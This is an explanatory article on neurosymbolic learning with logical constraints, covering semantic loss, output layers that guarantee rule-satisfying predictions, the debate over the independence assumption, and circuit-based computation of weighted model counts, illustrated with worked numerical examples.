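# Semantic loss and output layers that guarantee neural predictions satisfy logical constraints

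## What does it mean to guarantee that a prediction obeys a rule?

Learning with logical constraints is a branch of machine learning in which people write rules about a neural network's outputs and use them to train the network, change its design or correct its answers. It is part of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning. The rules usually record something obvious to a person. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) gives the example of a picture classifier with separate outputs for sharks, trout and fish, where the rules are that every shark and every trout is a fish and that no shark is a trout. A standard neural network can still output "shark, not a fish", because nothing in its design enforces these rules.

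Predictions that break rules are common. In *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints*, Giunchiglia (2022) wrote 243 rules for a set of driving videos, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time", and found that more than 90% of the predictions of the best models then available violated the rules. Newer systems have a similar problem. According to *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026), vision-language models, which take an image and reply in words, often get the finest category right but the intermediate levels above it wrong.

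### From a photograph to a set of labels

In multi-label classification, a network must attach to each input every label that applies, which may be several or none, whereas a network that reads handwritten digits picks exactly one label out of ten. In hierarchical multi-label classification, some labels are special cases of others, so assigning one label can require assigning others. Giunchiglia gives the example of software that annotates X-ray images with medical codes. The code "renal pelvis" sits several levels below "bio-system" in the hierarchy, so a prediction that includes "renal pelvis" but not "bio-system" must be wrong. These tasks can be large. In *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques*, Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) count up to 1,860 labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, when parent categories are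 added to the original 1,000, and 5,089 species in the nature collection iNaturalist.

A network for such a task has two parts. The first turns the input into a list of numbers, $z$, that summarises it. The second, the output layer, holds a list of weights $w_i$ for each label $i$, multiplies it with $z$ to get a score $a_i = w_i \cdot z$, and squeezes the score into a probability with the sigmoid function:

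$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, large positive scores give probabilities near 1, and large negative scores give probabilities near 0. The usual way to get yes/no answers is to predict yes for every label whose probability is at least 0.5, which means its score is at least 0. A choice of yes or no for every label is called an *assignment*.

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a hierarchy with the constraint "cat implies animal, and dog implies animal". If a network with these three labels outputs 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.4 for animal on some photograph, the threshold of 0.5 turns this into cat yes, dog no, animal no, which violates the constraint. This can happen because the three outputs share the summary $z$ but each has its own weights, and nothing ties the weights for "animal"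 to the weights for "cat".

### The rule as a formula

A propositional formula is an expression built from yes/no variables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). "Cat implies animal" fails only when cat is true and animal is false, so it means the same as ¬cat ∨ animal. An "or" of variables and negated variables, like this one, is a *clause*, and any propositional formula can take the form of an "and" of clauses. For the three labels the constraint becomes:

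$$(\neg \text{cat} \lor \text{animal}) \land (\neg \text{dog} \lor \text{animal})$$

An assignment *satisfies* the constraint if it makes the formula true. Three yes/no labels have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments, and five of them satisfy the constraint.

| Cat | Dog | Animal | Constraint | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | allowed | 0.108 |
| no | no | yes | allowed | 0.072 |
| no | yes | yes | allowed | 0.008 |
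| yes | no | yes | allowed | 0.288 |
| yes | yes | yes | allowed | 0.032 |
| yes | no | no | forbidden | 0.432 |
| no | yes | no | forbidden | 0.012 |
| yes | yes | no | forbidden | 0.048 |

The row with both a cat and a dog stays in because a photograph can show both. Excluding it requires a further clause, ¬cat ∨ ¬dog. People decide what goes into the formula, and a constraint that is false of the data would force wrong answers. Giunchiglia checked that each driving rule held for every annotated object in the videos. This check excludes rules like "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which real pedestrians break.

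The probabilities in the last column rest on the *independence assumption*: given the input, the probability of an assignment is the product of the separate label probabilities. If $y_i$ is 1 when label $i$ is true and 0 when it is false, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i:\, y_i = 1} p_i \; \prod_{i:\, y_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

For "cat, no dog, no animal" this gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.432. The assumption is that, for one fixed photograph, learning the truth about one label would not change the probability of another. The assumption is false for cat and animal, since a cat is always an animal. The probabilities of cat and animal can still rise and fall together across photographs, because both depend on $z$.

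Under this assumption, thresholding each label separately also picks the most probable assignment overall, because each factor in the product depends on only one label. In the example, that assignment is the forbidden "cat but not animal", with probability 0.432, compared with 0.288 for "cat and animal". Because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, all eight products are positive, so a network of this kind always gives some probability to a cat that is not an animal. Here the three forbidden rows have a total probability of 0.492.

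With 1,860 labels, the table would have $2^{1860}$ rows. Methods that need the total probability of the allowed rows therefore depend on circuits, which are compact graphs of sums and products that compute the total without listing the rows. These circuits stay small only for some constraints.

### Every input, any weights

A network gives a *hard guarantee* for a constraint if its prediction satisfies the constraint for every possible input, whatever the values of its weights. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) defines a compliant model by the first condition, that its predicted assignment satisfies the constraints for every input. One of the paper's motivating cases is software that recommends combinations of medicines, where a single pair with a known contraindication makes the recommendation unacceptable, however good the software is on average.

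The guarantee holds for any weights because of how the proofs work. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) prove in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* that their method's final prediction satisfies the formula for every possible list of scores $a$. The input and the weights affect the prediction only through the scores, so a proof about all scores covers all inputs and all weights, including random weights.

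An ordinary digit classifier already guarantees that its predictions obey the rule "exactly one of the ten labels is true". Written as a logical formula, this rule has one clause that requires at least one label to be true and 45 clauses, one per pair of labels, that prevent any two from being true together. The classifier outputs only the label with the highest score, so it cannot output "3 and 7", however badly it is trained. Methods in this field try to extend this guarantee to arbitrary formulas. Ledaguenel and colleagues show that their method reduces to the ordinary classifier when the formula is "exactly one".

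Definitions of the guarantee differ in strength. Ahmed and colleagues require the network to give every forbidden assignment a probability of exactly 0, so that neither its most probable answer nor a random sample from its distribution can break the rule. For hierarchies, Giunchiglia distinguishes two kinds of failure. A *logical violation* occurs when the network predicts a subclass without its parent at the chosen threshold. A *hierarchy violation* occurs whenever the network gives a subclass a higher probability than its parent. The example output, with cat at 0.8 and animal at 0.4, commits a hierarchy violation. It also commits a logical violation at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.3, where both classes pass, or at 0.9, where neither does. A network with no hierarchy violations has no logical violations at any threshold.

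A *soft constraint* is a rule that training encourages but predictions may still violate. The standard example is semantic loss, a training penalty that shrinks as the network puts more probability on allowed assignments.

A good test result does not guarantee that a network obeys a rule. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated artificial tasks with constraints of adjustable difficulty and trained several models on them. On the tasks with yes/no outputs, a model that predicts the outputs in sequence without access to the constraint had the best accuracy of the methods they compared and almost no violations. So a network can learn a rule from examples alone. But a network with a true violation rate of 0.03% would still show no violations on 10,000 test inputs about one time in twenty. The result also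 applies only to inputs like the test inputs and to the weights the network had when it was tested.

Verification software goes further than testing by trying to prove that a property holds for every input to a trained network. The proof covers only that network's current weights, so it no longer applies after retraining. Giunchiglia adds that verification typically scales badly, and proposes building the constraint into the model instead. For tagging holiday photographs, a measured violation rate near zero is probably enough. The case for a hard guarantee is strongest where a single violation does damage, as with the medicines, or where the inputs in use may drift away from the test set.

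### Where a constraint can act

*Only Project Once* (2026) distinguishes penalties in the training loss, output layers that satisfy the constraint by construction, and repair of an output the network has already produced. All three can use the same formula, but they handle the cat photograph differently.

A penalty in the loss changes only the network's weights. After training, the network still applies the 0.5 threshold to each label separately, without using the formula. If it outputs the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4 again, it will again predict a cat that is not an animal. Training can make such outputs rarer but cannot change what the threshold does with them, which is why Ahmed and colleagues say that loss-based methods cannot guarantee consistent predictions.

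A constraint layer replaces the last step of the network with a computation whose result always satisfies the formula. Since the layer is in place during training, the rest of the network can adjust to it.

Repair changes the network's finished prediction to an assignment that satisfies the constraint, without changing the network itself. Buleshnyi and colleagues define the repaired output as the nearest satisfying assignment, which for yes/no labels is the one that flips the fewest of them. In the running example, two assignments tie. Flipping one label turns "cat, no dog, no animal" into either "cat and animal" or "nothing at all", which both satisfy the constraint but are opposite readings of the photograph. The probabilities break the tie in favor of "cat and animal", which has probability 0.288 in the table, compared with 0.108 for "nothing at all".

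Ledaguenel and colleagues proved their guarantee for the method that chooses the most probable assignment among the allowed ones. They train the network in the ordinary way and apply the formula only at prediction time. They also prove that the method never makes a correct answer wrong. If the threshold already gives the true assignment, that assignment is the most probable of all. Because it satisfies the constraint, it is also the most probable of the allowed ones, so the method returns it. The proof requires the true labels to satisfy the constraint. It compares two ways of reading predictions from the same trained weights, so it does not show whether a network trained with a constraint layer would do better or worse.

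*Only Project Once* notes that recent methods also run the repair step during training, so the distinction between layers and repair is not sharp. The guarantee depends only on the last step before the final output. If that step can return only allowed assignments, the prediction obeys the rule, and earlier steps affect only its accuracy.

### Exact match and Hamming score

Researchers in this field score multi-label predictions in two main ways, which can rank networks differently. *Exact match* is the share of examples on which every label is right. The *Hamming score* is the share of individual labels that are right. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, so the true assignment is "cat and animal".

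| Prediction | Constraint | Exact match | Hamming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | forbidden | 0 | 2/3 |
| cat, dog, animal | allowed | 0 | 2/3 |
| nothing | allowed | 0 | 1/3 |
| cat, animal | allowed | 1 | 1 |

The Hamming score does not account for the contradiction, so the forbidden prediction in the first row scores the same as one allowed prediction and higher than another. When the true labels satisfy the constraint, exact match counts every forbidden prediction as wrong, so the exact match rate cannot exceed the share of predictions that satisfy the constraint.

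A network can get most individual outputs right and still often break the rule. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on maps from the game Warcraft II, where a network has to mark the lowest-weight path across a 12 × 12 grid and the constraint requires the marked squares to form a path. An image network with ordinary sigmoid outputs had a Hamming score (the share of squares labeled correctly) of 97.7%, but only 56.9% of its outputs were valid paths, and 55.0% matched the true path exactly. Replacing the sigmoids with a constraint layer made every output a valid path and raised exact matches to 78.2%, but lowered the Hamming score to 96.3%. A plausible reason is that a wrong but valid path can differ from the true one on many squares, whereas a broken path may miss only one or two.

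High consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy. The same paper compares two methods with hard guarantees on twelve real hierarchical datasets with between 56 and 4,130 labels. On the Cellcycle dataset, both methods were consistent on every example and had Hamming scores of about 98%, but they predicted every label correctly on only 3.05% and 3.79% of examples. Most labels in such data are "no" for most examples, so a network that always predicted "no" would also get a high Hamming score and satisfy every hierarchical constraint.

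## What does semantic loss do, and why does it not give a guarantee?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Training computes a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are bad, and then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A logical rule cannot be used directly in this process, because an assignment either satisfies the rule or breaks it, and a yes/no result provides no slope for adjusting the weights.

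Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, replaced the yes/no answer with a probability. Suppose someone draws an assignment at random, making each label true with the probability that the network gives it. Semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the chance that this assignment satisfies the formula. For a formula $\alpha$ and label probabilities $p$,

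$$L(\alpha, p) = -\log Z, \qquad Z = \sum_{y \,\models\, \alpha} \;\prod_{i:\, y_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, y_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

where $y \models \alpha$ means that the assignment $y$ satisfies $\alpha$. The sum $Z$ is the *weighted model count*: logicians call a satisfying assignment a model, and each model counts with its probability as its weight.

For the photograph with cat at 0.8, dog at 0.1 and animal at 0.4, $Z$ is the total of the five allowed rows. There is a quicker way to get it. The rule holds whenever "animal" is true, and when "animal" is false it holds only if "cat" and "dog" are false too:

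$$Z = 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.508$$

The loss is $-\ln 0.508 = 0.677$. It would be 0 if the allowed rows held all the probability, and it grows without limit as $Z$ approaches 0. Xu and colleagues multiply it by a weight $w$ and add it to the network's existing loss. The formula does not use the true labels, so training can also use unlabelled photographs, which is why Ledaguenel and colleagues consider penalties of this kind well suited to data with few labels.

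### What one training step does

The gradient shows how fast the loss changes when one probability changes. Training moves each probability against its gradient, so it raises a probability whose gradient is negative.

| Label | Probability | Gradient | Probability among the allowed rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.4 | −1.61 | 0.79 |
| Cat | 0.8 | +1.06 | 0.63 |
| Dog | 0.1 | +0.24 | 0.08 |

The animal value, for example, is $-(1 - 0.2 \times 0.9)/0.508$. Training therefore raises "animal", lowers "cat" and lowers "dog" slightly. The last column explains the pattern. The gradient with respect to the score $a_i$, rather than the probability, is $p_i$ minus the probability of label $i$ once the forbidden rows are removed, so training moves each label toward the probability it would have if the rule held.

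When the network predicts "cat" but not "animal", the loss pushes "cat" down and "animal" up at the same time, because the formula doesn't indicate whether the photograph shows a cat. That information has to come from labelled examples. One step can also be too small to fix the prediction. A step of size 1 on the three scores raises "animal" from 0.400 to 0.496 and $Z$ from 0.508 to 0.600, but thresholding at 0.5 still gives "cat" without "animal".

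### Axioms for the loss

Many other functions would reward a network for obeying a rule. Xu and colleagues argue for semantic loss by listing axioms that such a loss should satisfy and proving that only semantic loss satisfies them all. Most of the intuition comes from three of these axioms.

*Monotonicity* requires that a stricter formula never has a lower loss. Adding the clause ¬cat ∨ ¬dog to the running constraint removes the row with both animals, so $Z$ falls to 0.476 and the loss rises from 0.677 to 0.742. *Identity* requires zero loss when the network outputs exactly the assignment that the formula describes, for example the outputs 1, 0, 1 for "cat and not dog and animal". *Label-literal correspondence* requires the loss for a single-label formula to be proportional to the cross-entropy for that label, the standard loss for labelled data, so an ordinary training label can be treated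 as a simple constraint. For example, the loss for the formula "animal" must be proportional to $-\log 0.4$.

These three do not single out one function. The uniqueness theorem, which holds up to a constant factor, needs further axioms from the paper's appendix, and its proof relies heavily on two of them. One requires that the losses of formulas about separate sets of labels add up, and the other that, for two formulas that cannot both be true, the quantity $K^{-L}$ adds up for some constant $K$. Probabilities of exclusive events add in the same way, so $K^{-L}$ can be shown to be a probability, and the definition follows.

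The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the last axiom comes close to assuming that the loss is the logarithm of a probability. The additivity axiom for separate labels also introduces the independence assumption, by forcing the probability of a full assignment to be a product over labels. The later dispute is about that product.

### The same rule in different words

Because semantic loss is monotonic, equivalent formulas have the same loss. Each formula implies the other, so neither can have a lower loss. Semantic loss therefore depends only on which rows of the table the formula allows.

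The main alternative translates the formula itself into arithmetic, symbol by symbol. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) studies the versions based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. DL2 ("Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics") is closely related. According to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), DL2 represents complete truth as 0 and worse violations as larger numbers. It translates $x \le y$ into $\max(x - y, 0)$, "and" into a sum, and "or" into a product. DL2 has no separate operation for "not", so users have to express negation through comparisons. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) attributes the missing operation to DL2's range of values.

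For the cat photograph, adding and multiplying penalties gives different losses for two ways of writing the same rule. "Cat is false" means that its probability is at most 0, which gives a penalty of 0.8, and "animal is true" means that its probability is at least 1, which gives a penalty of 0.6. The penalty for "dog is false" is 0.1. Writing the rule as the usual two clauses gives a loss of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.54. Writing it as a list of its five allowed rows joined by "or" gives a loss of 6.86, because each row becomes a sum of three penalties and the five sums are multiplied. The semantic loss is 0.677 for both versions.

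The two forms differ in more than scale. With the two clauses, DL2 pushes "cat" and "dog" down equally hard. With the list of rows, it pushes "dog", which was already at 0.1, about nine times as hard as "cat". Rewriting a rule for readability would therefore change what the network learns.

Xu and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tried to train a digit classifier with a fuzzy version of "exactly one label is true" in two encodings. One had a constant value and the other varied by less than 0.01, so neither gave a usable training signal. In that logic, "or" adds truth values and caps the sum at 1. A network that can't tell the digits apart and gives each of the ten classes 0.1 therefore fully satisfies "at least one", as well as the 45 "not both" clauses. For the same output, $Z$ is 0.387 and the semantic loss is 0.95.

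Fuzzy losses are faster to compute, since each takes a single pass through the formula, while $Z$ can require a large circuit. They also sometimes do as well as semantic loss in practice. *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (Ahmed, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared semantic loss with a fuzzy loss on finding entities in text and the relations between them, where rules limit which types of entity a relation can join. On a dataset of scientific papers with 75 labelled examples per relation, semantic loss got 23.7% of cases fully right and the fuzzy loss 19.5%. With three examples per relation, both got about 6.5%.

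### The 2018 experiments

Xu and colleagues first used the simplest rule, "exactly one of ten", on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They kept the labels of only 100 training images, ten per digit, and trained the same network ten times with semantic loss and ten times without. They then used two rules with far more structure. In one task, a network receives a 4 × 4 grid with about a third of its connections removed and has to mark the connections on the shortest path between two points. The rule is that the marked connections form a path between those points. In the other task, a network receives a person's ranking of six types of sushi and predicts the ranking of four more, as 16 yes/no labels of the form "type $i$ is in position $j$". The rule is that the labels describe a ranking.

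| Task | Measure | Network alone | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 labels | accuracy | 78.46% | 98.38% |
| Grid paths | exact match | 5.62% | 28.51% |
| Grid paths | Hamming score | 85.91% | 83.14% |
| Grid paths | valid paths | 6.99% | 69.89% |
| Sushi rankings | exact match | 1.01% | 13.59% |
| Sushi rankings | Hamming score | 75.78% | 72.43% |
| Sushi rankings | valid rankings | 2.72% | 55.28% |

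The MNIST gain comes from more confident predictions and has little to do with consistency, because a digit classifier that outputs its top class already obeys the rule. The loss is 0.95 when every class has an output of 0.1 and about 0.02 when one class has an output of 0.99, so training pushes the network to assign high probability to one digit on every unlabelled image. The loss does not favor the right digit, but with 100 labels the network's top class is usually already correct, so raising its probability helps.

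Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. A penalty on entropy, with no logic in it, reached 96.27% accuracy, which is about nine-tenths of the improvement from semantic loss. Ladder networks, then the leading method, reached 98.94%. The digit experiment therefore mostly shows the value of confident guesses on unlabelled data, and the evidence for the logic itself comes from the path and ranking experiments.

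Those two tasks have so many forbidden assignments that a network with separate outputs almost never produces an allowed one. Ranking four items takes 16 yes/no labels, and only 24 of the 65,536 ways to fill them in are valid rankings. Picking one of the 24 at random would be exactly right about 4% of the time, which is more often than the plain network was. Adding semantic loss raised the exact match rate well above chance but lowered the Hamming score, because the penalty for breaking the rule competes with the penalty for getting individual labels wrong.

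### When all the data have labels

With all of the roughly 60,000 training labels available, semantic loss barely changed accuracy on digits, which was 99.36% with it and 99.34% without it. On two other image collections, accuracy differed by less than 0.1 points. The true labels always satisfy the rule, so once a network reproduces them with high confidence, $Z$ is close to 1 on every training example, and both semantic loss and its gradient are close to 0.

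The path and ranking experiments also had labels for every training example, but there the loss helped a great deal because Xu and colleagues chose small networks and difficult outputs so that the network could not easily fit the data. The path task had only 1,600 examples. With full labels, semantic loss therefore matters only while the network still puts noticeable probability on forbidden assignments.

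### Why violations remain

After training with semantic loss, three in ten of the predicted grid paths were still invalid, as were almost half of the predicted sushi rankings. One reason is that the trained network still thresholds each label separately. Another is that semantic loss is a penalty, so training can lower the total loss by allowing some violations in exchange for more correct labels. Xu and colleagues chose the penalty's weight $w$ by testing values on held-out data, and used 0.005 for the digits and 0.5 for the paths.

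A low enough semantic loss on an input does rule out violations on that input. If thresholding the probabilities at 0.5 breaks a clause with $k$ labels, each label has a probability of at least 0.5 of taking the value that breaks it, so the forbidden assignments have a total probability of at least $2^{-k}$. A violation of a two-label clause in a hierarchy therefore gives a loss of at least $-\ln 0.75 \approx 0.288$. If the average loss over a training set is 0.01, at most 3.5% of its examples can violate the rule.

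The bound covers only the inputs that went into the average. The loss on photographs the network meets later can take any value, so training with this penalty doesn't guarantee that predictions for them satisfy the rule. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* between guiding a model in training and enforcing a rule on its future outputs. A user could compute the semantic loss on each new photograph, since it needs no labels, but checking the rule directly is easier. Either way, the user still needs a way to replace an answer that fails.

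### Adding confidence in the allowed answers

Semantic loss drops to 0 once the allowed rows hold all the probability, even if it is spread thinly among them, so a network can minimise the loss without committing to one answer. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) argues that a good classifier should also be confident about most inputs, including unlabelled ones, because examples of one class tend to form clusters.

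An ordinary entropy penalty would be a poor way to get this confidence. On the cat photograph it would push each label toward its nearest extreme, so 0.8 for "cat" would go to 1 and 0.4 for "animal" would go to 0, and the network would become sure of the forbidden answer. In their entropy paper, Ahmed and colleagues therefore compute the entropy over the allowed assignments only:

$$H(Y \mid \alpha) = -\sum_{y \,\models\, \alpha} P(y \mid \alpha)\, \log P(y \mid \alpha), \qquad P(y \mid \alpha) = \frac{P(y)}{Z}$$

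In the example, dividing the probabilities of the five allowed rows by their sum, 0.508, gives "cat and animal" a share of 0.57 and "nothing" a share of 0.21. The entropy of the five shares is 1.17, compared with 1.61 if they were equal. The entropy term pushes the network to concentrate probability on one of the five allowed rows, while semantic loss moves probability out of the three forbidden rows. The circuit that computes $Z$ also computes the entropy, in time proportional to the circuit's size.

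On the grid task, semantic loss alone gave 69.9% valid paths, semantic loss with ordinary entropy 75.2%, and semantic loss with the restricted entropy 91.6%. On the sushi task, adding the restricted entropy to semantic loss raised valid rankings from 69.8% to 96.0%. Semantic loss alone had reached only 55.28% on the same task in 2018, so results depend noticeably on the training run. Exact matches rose much less, from 28.5% to 30.1% on paths and from 15.0% to 18.2% on rankings, so most of the newly valid answers were still wrong.

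The gain in validity also shrank on a harder problem. On the Warcraft maps, semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 56.9% to 67.4%, and the entropy term raised it to 69.8%. Exact matches went from 44.8% to 50.9% and then 55.0%. (The later paper on constraint layers gives 55.0% for the plain network, so one of the two figures may be a copying slip.)

### The dispute over independence

Entropy regularisation encourages confident predictions. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue that semantic loss already makes predictions overconfident, and that the independence assumption is the cause.

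Two labels and the rule "exactly one is true" are enough to see the problem. Let the probabilities be $p$ and $q$. Then

$$1 - Z = p\,q + (1 - p)(1 - q)$$

Neither term can be negative, so $Z = 1$ requires both to be 0, which happens only at $p = 1, q = 0$ or $p = 0, q = 1$. A network with no evidence for either label should give each a probability of 0.5, but this puts a total probability of 0.5 on "both" and "neither", for a loss of 0.693. To reach zero loss, the network must give a probability of 1 to whichever label it already favors and 0 to the other.

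Switching from one solution to the other later in training is also difficult, because any continuous path between them passes through a point where $p = q$. At that point $Z$ is at most 0.5, so the semantic loss is at least 0.693. A model that gives each full assignment its own probability avoids this barrier, because it can put 0.5 on "only the first" and 0.5 on "only the second", which gives $Z = 1$.

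Van Krieken and colleagues prove the general version with *implicants*. An implicant is an assignment to some of the labels that makes the formula true whatever values the others take. Under independence, semantic loss reaches 0 exactly when the labels that the network is certain about form an implicant. How much this restricts the network depends on the rule. In the cat hierarchy, "animal is true" is an implicant, so a network can be sure of the animal and undecided between cat and dog with zero loss. If it is undecided between a cat and a cushion, the loss is positive. With "cat" and "animal" both at 0.5 and "dog" at 0, $Z$ is 0.75, although a belief split evenly between "cat and animal" and "nothing" would be consistent with the rule.

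Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) replied in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the bias comes from leaving out negative examples. In their task, a pair of digit images stands for a red and a green light, where a 1 means "on", and the network is told only whether the pair obeys the rule "not both on". When the training data included pairs that broke the rule, a network with independent outputs learned to read the digits almost perfectly. Without those pairs, it predicted "both off" every time.

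The experiment is convincing for tasks where the network learns whether a rule holds. Their further claim, that semantic loss originally included a term for negative examples, is inconsistent with the 2018 definition, which has no such term. The reply is also of limited use for consistency rules. "Every cat is an animal" is true of every photograph, so there are no negative examples to add. Faronius and Dos Martires point out that in such cases semantic loss usually accompanies an ordinary loss on labelled data, which can counteract the bias where labels exist.

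van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, answered that the traffic-light task was too easy. Two lit lights can only be two 1s, so those pairs reveal what a 1 looks like. They changed the rule so that the label records whether two digits, each 0 or 1, differ. Now a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the labels right, and nothing in the data exposes the swap. All 20 networks with independent outputs learned the labels, and 11 of them learned the swapped digits. The best response to such data would be to stay undecided between the two readings, which an independent network cannot do without getting the labels wrong.

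The model comparison in the same paper complicates this account. It includes a joint model, with one output per pair of digits, and a sequential model that predicts the second digit given the first. Each was trained either with semantic loss or with a loss that favors equal probability on all allowed assignments. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

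| Model and loss | Digits right, traffic lights | Calibration error, "differ" task |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.87% | 54.96 |
| Joint, semantic loss | 69.32% | 45.03 |
| Sequential, semantic loss | 99.91% | 54.97 |
| Joint, equal-probability loss | 75.73% | 6.62 |
| Sequential, equal-probability loss | 88.83% | 10.24 |

With semantic loss, the sequential model was as overconfident as the independent one. Dropping the independence assumption lets a model leave an answer undecided, but the sequential model did so only with a different loss, which lowered digit accuracy by 11 points on the easier task. The 2024 paper had found a milder form of this problem, in which models without the assumption still drifted toward certainty under semantic loss. So the paper's claim to "settle this question" holds for what independent models can represent, but what a network learns depends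 at least as much on the loss as on the independence assumption.

Researchers have since looked for ways to drop the independence assumption without losing speed. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps the assumption only within each small step, where the model fills in some hidden labels given the ones already visible. Over many steps, the labels can become dependent on each other. In 2026, Marra and colleagues described the belief that symbolic concepts must be independent as a misconception in the field, and called independence a modelling choice. The 2024 theorem still applies to any system that makes this choice, as semantic loss did in its original form.

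## When can the probability of a constraint be computed exactly?

Training with semantic loss requires computing the weighted model count $Z$, the total probability of the allowed assignments, for every example. Adding up their probabilities one by one quickly becomes impractical. For example, the rule "at least one of 50 labels is true" allows $2^{50} - 1$ assignments, about a quadrillion. But it forbids only one, so $Z$ is 1 minus the probability that all 50 labels are false. The cat rule also had a shortcut. No known shortcut works for every formula, and there is strong evidence that none exists.

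If every label has probability 0.5, all $2^n$ rows are equally likely, so $2^n Z$ is the number of allowed rows. A fast method for computing $Z$ would therefore also count the satisfying assignments of any formula. A method is fast here if its running time grows like a fixed power of the formula's size, such as $n^2$, rather than exponentially, like $2^n$. Counting satisfying assignments is *#P-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist when any single proposed solution is easy to check.

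Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. If every clause has the form "a or b" with no negations, making every label true satisfies the formula, but Ledaguenel and colleagues list counting the solutions of such formulas as intractable.

### From a formula to a circuit

Take the rule "exactly one of three labels is true", with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. Written as clauses, the rule is an "and" of four parts. The clause $x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3$ requires at least one label to be true, and each of the three pairs of labels has a clause, such as $\neg x_1 \lor \neg x_2$, that prevents both from being true.

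Replacing each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition gives 1.3 × 1.1 × 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.80, which cannot be a probability. The same replacement works on an equivalent formula that Xu and colleagues use as their example. That formula joins the three allowed rows with "or", and each row is an "and" of three parts, such as $x_1 \land \neg x_2 \land \neg x_3$ for the row where only the first label is true.

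Each "and" becomes a product and each "or" a sum:

$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.336 + 0.036 + 0.096 = 0.468$$

*Knowledge compilation* translates a formula, once and in advance, into a form that permits this. The crudest way is to list the allowed rows. A compiler instead picks a label, works out what the rest of the formula requires if the label is true and if it is false, and repeats this for the next label. For example, when exactly one label must be true, the other labels must all be false if $x_1$ is true, and exactly one of them must be true if $x_1$ is false. At each later step, the remaining labels face one of these same two requirements, so the compiler can build each requirement once and reuse it. The result is a *circuit*, a graph of sums and products in which several later steps can use the same intermediate result.

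| Labels covered | None is true | Exactly one is true |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | not needed | 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.468 |

Each extra label adds three multiplications, so 1,000 labels take about 3,000, compared with about a million for listing the rows. A second pass through the circuit, from the result back down to the labels, computes the gradient needed for training, also in time proportional to the circuit's size.

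### What makes a circuit give the right answer

Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, set out the properties that decide which calculations a circuit supports.

A circuit is *decomposable* if the parts joined by each "and" share no labels. Multiplying probabilities is valid only for independent events, and parts that share a label generally are not independent. For example, with cat at 0.8, dog at 0.1 and animal at 0.4, the clause "cat implies animal" has probability 0.52 and "dog implies animal" has 0.94. Their product is 0.489, but the true $Z$ is 0.508, because both clauses contain "animal".

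A circuit is *deterministic* if the alternatives that each "or" joins can never be true together. Without this property, the sum counts some rows twice. In an appendix, Ahmed and colleagues compile the cat rule by hand, and their printed formula for "cat or dog" joins "cat, with or without a dog" to "dog, with or without a cat". A photograph with both animals falls under both alternatives, so the sum is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 instead of the correct 0.82. Changing the second alternative to "dog without a cat" fixes the error.

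A circuit is *smooth* if the alternatives joined by each "or" mention the same labels. The shortcut for the cat rule, "animal, or else none of the three", is not smooth, because the first alternative leaves out cat and dog. It still gives the right $Z$, since the probabilities of "cat" and "not cat" add up to 1, as do those of "dog" and "not dog". But replacing every label and negated label with 1 should give the number of allowed rows, which is 5, and here it gives 2.

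A missing label can also spoil the search for the most probable allowed assignment, which takes the larger alternative at each "or" instead of the sum. Suppose all three labels have probability 0.4. The unsmooth circuit compares 0.4 for "animal" with 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 for "nothing" and picks "animal". But the best full assignment with an animal has probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, so "nothing" is the correct choice. Multiplying the short alternative by "cat or not cat" and "dog or not dog" fixes the error. Darwiche and Marquis show that this repair always takes little computation, whereas it is hard to make a circuit decomposable, or to make it deterministic while keeping it decomposable.

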